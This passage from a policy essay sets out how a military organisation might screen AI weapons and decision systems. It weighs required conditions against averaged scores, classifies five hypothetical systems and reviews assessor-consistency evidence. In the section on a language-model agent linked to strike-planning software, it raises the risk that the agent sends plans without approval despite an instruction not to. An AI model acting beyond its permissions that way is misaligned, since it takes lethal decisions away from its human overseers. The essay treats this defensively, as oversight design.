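An official may not know the answer, like the three in the KJZZ report who could not say whether anyone would monitor their AI projects. If a form offers only "yes" and "no", the official may tick "yes" because monitoring is department policy, or "no" because nobody has arranged it yet. A reader of the form could not tell that either answer was a guess.

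If a form averages only the scores an applicant provides, a supplier can raise its average by not testing its weakest feature and leaving that answer blank. For example, a supplier with scores of 1 for autonomy limits, 1 for oversight and 0.5 for shutdown gets an average of 0.83, but leaving shutdown blank raises the average to 1.

Another approach is to count missing evidence as a zero. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) do this in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, where they score cyber operations from public records because they can't run their own tests. This prevents a system from passing because evidence is missing, but a buyer usually needs to tell a bad result from a missing one. Engineers have to redesign an abort command that failed in tests, whereas an untested one may only need a day of testing on the range.

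Enhanced review should allow work that would answer the open question, such as flights without a live warhead. A research funder, who will see many unknowns, can pay for a first stage and hold back the rest of the money. The reviewer should also set a deadline, and the organisation should refuse the mode under review if the applicant still has no evidence by then. Otherwise, a supplier could keep a system in review indefinitely while customers kept using a "trial" version.

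### Required conditions or weighted scores?

Adding up scores can hide a serious failure, even though it may look more precise than a table of conditions. Suppose a form scores autonomy limits, oversight and shutdown from 0 to 1 and passes any system with an average of at least 0.6. A loitering munition attacks only military radars within a fixed time and area, so it gets 1 for autonomy limits. Commanders plan each launch carefully and catch planted mistakes in the mission plans, so it gets 1 for oversight. It gets 0 for shutdown because nobody can stop it after it loses contact, but it still passes with an average of 0.67.

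*(1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.67*

Averaging the answers lets a munition pass the screening even if nobody can stop it, because careful planning offsets the lack of an abort command. But however careful the planning, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian convoy parks beside the target radar.

With a threshold of 0.6, no set of weights ensures that a zero on any one of the three criteria fails the system. If the other two scores are perfect, a zero for shutdown fails the system only if shutdown carries more than 40 percent of the weight. Oversight and autonomy limits would each need more than 40 percent too, and the total would exceed 100 percent. A threshold of 0.7 with equal weights would fail any system with a zero, but scores of 1, 1 and 0.2 would still pass with an average of 0.73.

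The cyber-weapons rubric has the same weakness, as its authors point out. Nayak and colleagues score how well a state understands a weapon, can predict it, can override it, has time to intervene and can audit it afterwards. Override has the largest weight, 30 percent. A weapon with 0.60 for override and 1 for everything else totals

*0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.88*

which is just above their main threshold of 0.875. On their scale, 0.5 for override means that the abort command depends on a channel that may be unavailable, so 0.60 is not much better. The minimum they derive for override alone is about 0.93. They therefore require a check of each component as well as the total, which amounts to adding required conditions to the score.

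Scores do have advantages over a table. If a table sends 80 systems to enhanced review, scores can rank them so that specialists know which one to open first. Scores also show by how much a system meets or misses a condition. If the shutdown deadline is eight seconds, a drone that shuts down in three seconds and one that takes seven and a half both meet it, but the second leaves almost no margin for a tired operator. A table also gives the same "not met" to a drone that narrowly misses a required figure and to one with no abort command at all, while a score would show the first drone's engineers how close they are.

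The Department of Defense's voluntary *Defense AI Guide on Risk* gives an example that combines the two methods. Staff score each risk by its probability and consequences, then add up the scores in categories such as technology and operations. They might accept a system only if every risk scores below 6, there is no risk of human or environmental harm, and each category totals less than 30. Under the limit on individual risks, one severe risk can rule out a system even if the category totals are low. A weapons buyer would have to replace the requirement of no human harm, because no weapon could meet it. The guide says its questions are not go/no-go criteria.

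Totals are also flawed because they depend on how finely an assessor divides the risks. One assessor might list "the abort command may fail" as a single risk worth 4. A more careful assessor might list failures of the radio, the display and the fuse separately at 4 each, for a total of 12, which makes the same system look three times as risky.

It is best to decide each system's outcome with required conditions, then use scores to rank the systems that received the same outcome. A high score can move a system up the queue for enhanced review, but it can't turn a refusal into an approval.

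### Five systems classified

The following systems and test results are hypothetical.

| System | Lethal use | Autonomy limits | Shutdown | Oversight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply planner | No | Selects no targets | Met | Unknown | Ordinary review |
| Target-recommendation software | Yes | Met | Met within limits | Unknown | Enhanced review |
| Ship's missile defence in automatic mode | Yes | Met | Met within limits | Met | Conditional approval |
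| Radar-seeking loitering munition that loses contact | Yes | Met | Not met | Met | Refusal |
| Language-model agent connected to strike-planning software | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Enhanced review |

**The supply planner** decides which depot sends fuel and spare parts to each base, and places the orders itself. Its sample outputs contain no targets or weapons, it exchanges messages only with depots, and all its users work in supply offices. Staff can switch it off and plan by hand. Nobody has measured how well they catch its mistakes, but that doesn't affect the classification because the system has no lethal use. The ordinary review should still cover its reliability, because its mistakes could leave an army without fuel. Connecting it to a program that directs artillery would change the answer on lethal use to unknown and lead to an enhanced review.

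**The target-recommendation software** ranks buildings for an air force staff. An officer has to approve each recommendation before a pilot receives it, so the software meets the autonomy condition. In an exercise, staff took nine minutes to remove a withdrawn recommendation from every target list. That is fast enough for strikes at least an hour after approval, but not for urgent ones. As evidence of oversight, the supplier reports that officers reject 3 percent of recommendations, but this doesn't show how many errors they miss.

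A test with planted errors would determine whether the buyer should approve the software. Suppose the buyer plants 100 errors and decides in advance that officers must catch at least 90 of them. If they catch 93, the buyer can approve the software for planned strikes, with a cap on how many recommendations each officer reviews per shift. If they catch 60 and the staff cannot slow down or add reviewers, the buyer should reject it.

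**The ship's missile defence** has an automatic mode in which it picks out incoming missiles and fires at them while sailors watch. This mode is fully autonomous, but the system attacks only fast objects on a course towards the ship, and it switches itself off after a period the captain sets. The crew cannot stop the first burst, but they can stop the next one within two seconds. Independent testers have watched the crew handle false alarms and friendly aircraft at sea. Conditional approval is more sensible than applying a rule that every attack must be stoppable, which would lead to refusal and leave the crew exposed to missiles that arrive faster than people can react. The conditions could be that the captain turns on automatic mode only when expecting an attack, and that friendly aircraft stay out of a published zone.

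The outcome would change if the maker added small boats to the target list. A boat may carry fishermen, and the weapon's crew usually has minutes to look at it, so the reason for accepting a first burst that no one can stop would no longer apply. The buyer should refuse that version unless a person approves each boat as a target.

The radar-seeking munition, which passed the averaging test with 0.67, can search for two hours. If it loses contact after ten minutes, it keeps choosing targets for another 110 minutes, and nobody can stop it. It fails the shutdown condition, so the organisation should refuse this version.

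In nearly two hours, a ceasefire may begin or friendly troops may capture the radar, whereas an artillery shell usually lands within a minute or two of someone choosing where it will go. An army could object that shells can't be recalled either, and that radars rarely stop being military targets. These are good points, and the US directive could allow such a weapon if it kept within its limits and passed the senior review. A version that stopped selecting targets when it lost contact, flew towards home and disarmed itself could get conditional approval once tests confirmed this behaviour. So could a version that attacked only one radar whose position the crew had entered, if it flew there directly and arrived before the information was likely to be out of date.

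**The language-model agent** reads intelligence reports and operates strike-planning software through an officer's account. It has a lethal use because it drafts target lists, although its supplier calls it an assistant. The officer's account can also send finished plans to air crews, and nobody has established whether the agent can do this without approval. Revoking the account would stop new actions but may not recall a plan already sent. Officers see the finished plan but not which reports the agent ignored.

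What the planning software allows the agent's account to do matters most here. If the software blocks everything except reading and drafting, the autonomy condition is met, and the reviewers can move on to shutdown and oversight. An instruction to the agent not to send plans is weaker evidence, because the agent may misread it or fail to follow it. If the agent can send plans without approval and the owner won't remove that permission, the buyer should refuse the connection.

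This case also shows why the screener should classify the agent and the planning software together. The Department of Defense guide scores linked systems by adding a share of one system's risk to the other's. If one system has a social risk total of 7 and influences the other by 30 percent, staff add 0.30 × 7 = 2.1 to the second system's total. This accounts for risk that passes from one system to the other, but not for a new ability that neither has alone. Here, connecting the two systems may remove the need for a person to turn an intelligence report into a strike plan.

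### Would another assessor reach the same result?

People often classify the same system differently, and they have more trouble with autonomy than with impact. The best evidence comes from a survey experiment by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) reports that 361 people in the United States made 1,831 classifications in September and December 2020. Each person read short descriptions of three to five systems and classified them with one of four frameworks. Three frameworks covered only autonomy and impact, while the fourth covered nine characteristics. Aiken counted a classification as consistent if at least 65 percent of respondents chose the same level, and as accurate if at least 65 percent matched the experts' choice.

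Respondents using the most successful of the three shorter frameworks classified impact consistently for five of eight systems, but autonomy for only two. The average respondent matched the experts on 73 percent of impact questions and 48 percent of autonomy questions. Respondents using the longer framework classified autonomy consistently for only one of seven systems, a program that predicts drug interactions, and most of them disagreed with the experts about it.

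Aegis, a ship-based missile defence system, was easier to classify. Respondents classified both its autonomy and its impact consistently and accurately with all three shorter frameworks, perhaps because the description made clear that the system detects incoming missiles and fires interceptors at them. Respondents had more trouble when a description didn't mention a specific use, which is a good reason to reject vague supplier descriptions before classifying a product.

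The wording of the framework may matter too. The most successful short framework called its autonomy levels "action", "decision" and "perception", and Aiken credits these descriptive labels with better results than "high", "medium" and "low". But the framework that used "high", "medium" and "low" also had longer definitions and an extra level, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. CSET's *Classifying AI Systems*, the questionnaire that respondents saw, shows that another framework defined its three levels in the same words as the most successful one but labelled them "significant", "some" and "minimal". These two frameworks differed little in consistency on autonomy, so the labels alone probably had a modest effect.

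The evidence for giving people a summary grid is stronger. In the first round, the researchers showed the grid to a random subset of one framework's users, who classified more consistently and accurately than the rest. A screening form should therefore include the decision table and the question "who selects the target?" instead of "how autonomous is the system?"

The 11 US government officials who took the survey matched the experts 58 percent of the time, only slightly more often than the members of the public, who matched them 52 percent of the time. The officials were also less consistent on autonomy than on impact, though 11 people are too few to prove much. Defence staff might still do better than the public respondents, who took about 11 minutes and couldn't ask questions. The experts disagreed with each other about some systems, so "accurate" here means only that a respondent agreed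 with the experts' combined answer.

CSET's definition of impact required respondents to consider both what happens if a system acts when it shouldn't and what happens if it fails to act when it should, and then use the worse of the two. This rule is useful for any screen, because averaging the two would make a missile defence that rarely fires by mistake but often fails to respond to real missiles look moderately safe. A screen would still need the question about lethal use. The definition counts serious disruption of an organisation's main work as high impact, so the supply planner could get the same rating as a missile.

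### A pass that three raters did not repeat

The cyber-weapons rubric gave different results when Nayak and colleagues, who developed it, and three separate raters used it on the same system. Nayak and colleagues scored eleven cyber operations that governments or security firms had attributed to states, including the Stuxnet attack on Iranian centrifuges, and one hypothetical defensive system with a real-time kill switch. All eleven operations failed, while the hypothetical system scored 0.91 and passed the threshold of 0.875. That threshold applies when the most civilian-looking target has an 85 percent chance of being civilian. For targets that are certainly civilian, the threshold rises to 0.98, and the hypothetical system fails even on Nayak and colleagues' scores.

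The three raters, instances of one large language model working separately, then scored all twelve cases without seeing the authors' results. They also gave failing scores to the eleven real operations, but they scored the hypothetical system between 0.80 and 0.82, which failed it as well. According to the paper, these raters do not replace a panel of human experts.

Their scores were closely correlated, at 0.97 where 1 is perfect. The same agreement among three people would be stronger evidence, because copies of one model probably share the same mistakes. The raters worked from one-line summaries. If they followed the rule to score missing information low, they may have marked the system down for details that its inventors knew but the summary left out. However, the authors may have been generous, because they designed the hypothetical system to show that passing was possible.

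Either way, the rubric was reliable for systems far below the threshold and unreliable for one close to it. The paper describes the pass as its weakest claim, and calculates that lowering every score by slightly more than 0.035 would reverse it. An organisation should expect its own screen to have the same weakness near the threshold, and spend most of its effort on borderline cases.

### Two assessors and a route for disagreement

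These results are a good reason to have two people classify each lethal system separately. Suppose two assessors each answer the autonomy question correctly 48 percent of the time, the average for respondents using CSET's best short framework, and their errors are independent. Both would be right in 23 percent of cases, only one in 50 percent, and neither in 27 percent. Their answers would differ whenever only one was right, and also when both were wrong in different ways, so comparing answers would reveal a problem in at least half of all cases.

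In practice, the two assessors' errors are unlikely to be independent, because both can rely on the same misleading brochure. At least one of them should watch a demonstration or examine the test logs. They should write down their answers before talking to each other, since otherwise the junior assessor may defer to the senior one.

Written reasons make a disagreement easier to resolve. For each answer, an assessor can state the fact, the evidence for it and the rule that makes the answer a pass or a failure. Suppose one assessor writes "semi-autonomous, because the operator approves each target", and the other writes "fully autonomous, because the drone attacks after ten seconds without an objection". They disagree about a fact, and a demonstration can settle it. If both accept that six vehicles on a screen are the target but disagree on whether they form a "specific group", more testing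 won't help. A third person has to interpret the rule and record the interpretation so later assessors can follow it.

That person should have a deadline and should not work for the office that wants the system. Until that person decides, the organisation should apply the stricter outcome. It should also keep the rejected argument on file, because it may turn out to describe how the system eventually fails.

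A second assessor takes up more staff time, and the Pentagon has few specialists. According to KJZZ, the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had permission in 2023 to hire ten people but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. An organisation with so few specialists could use two assessors for every lethal or uncertain system and for a random sample of the systems that one assessor called non-lethal. If the second assessor often disagreed on the sample, the organisation would need to check more of the systems called non-lethal.

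Assessors may also face pressure to approve. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that under a Pentagon memorandum of 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, officials must give reasons for every denial, and if they do not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the office of the defence secretary.

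Recording delays makes sense, because a base without defences can lose people while officials deliberate. Giving each obstacle a named owner and a time limit, as the policy also requires, would improve most review processes. But if only refusals need a written explanation, approval becomes the easier choice for a busy official. In its 2023 directive, the Department of Defense requires officials to document why a weapon is exempt from the senior review, and says they should do so before formal development and again before fielding. A screen should likewise require written reasons for approvals, including what harm could follow if the approval is wrong.

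### What reopens a classification

A classification holds only for the version, users and conditions that the assessors examined.

| Change | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New mode | An update lets a drone search for its own targets | Autonomy limits, shutdown and oversight in that mode |
| Model update | A new language model misreads different kinds of report | Sample outputs, permissions and planted-error tests |
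| New user | A supply office lends its planner to an artillery staff | Lethal use, designated personnel and training |
| New environment | A ship moves from open sea to a busy strait | Area limits, time to abort and false alarms |
| New integration | An agent gains access to the software that assigns aircraft | All four questions, for the combined system |
| Incident or near miss | An abort command arrives too late in an exercise | The answer it contradicts, and any others that rely on the same test |

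The US Department of Defense's directive requires a new senior review if, among other grounds, the countermeasures expected from an enemy change so much that the weapon falls outside its original approval. A new jammer, for example, could make last year's shutdown tests worthless even if the weapon had not changed. The buyer would not learn of this from the supplier's update notices, so someone in the buyer's organisation has to watch for it.

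Most organisations cannot repeat every test after each small software update, but they can run a fixed set of test cases each time and reopen the file if the results differ by more than an agreed amount. They should compare the results with those of the version that the assessors approved, not the previous one. Suppose an organisation tolerates a drop of two percentage points in how often a drone correctly rejects tractors. If ten updates each lower the figure by one point, every update passes when compared with the one before, although the drone now does ten points worse than the approved version.

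The approval should also specify what happens while assessors review the system. After a planned update, users can usually keep the old version until the review ends. After an incident, they should stop using the affected mode unless stopping would create a greater danger, as it might on a ship whose crew expects a missile attack. In that case, a named commander can keep the mode in use for a few days and record why.
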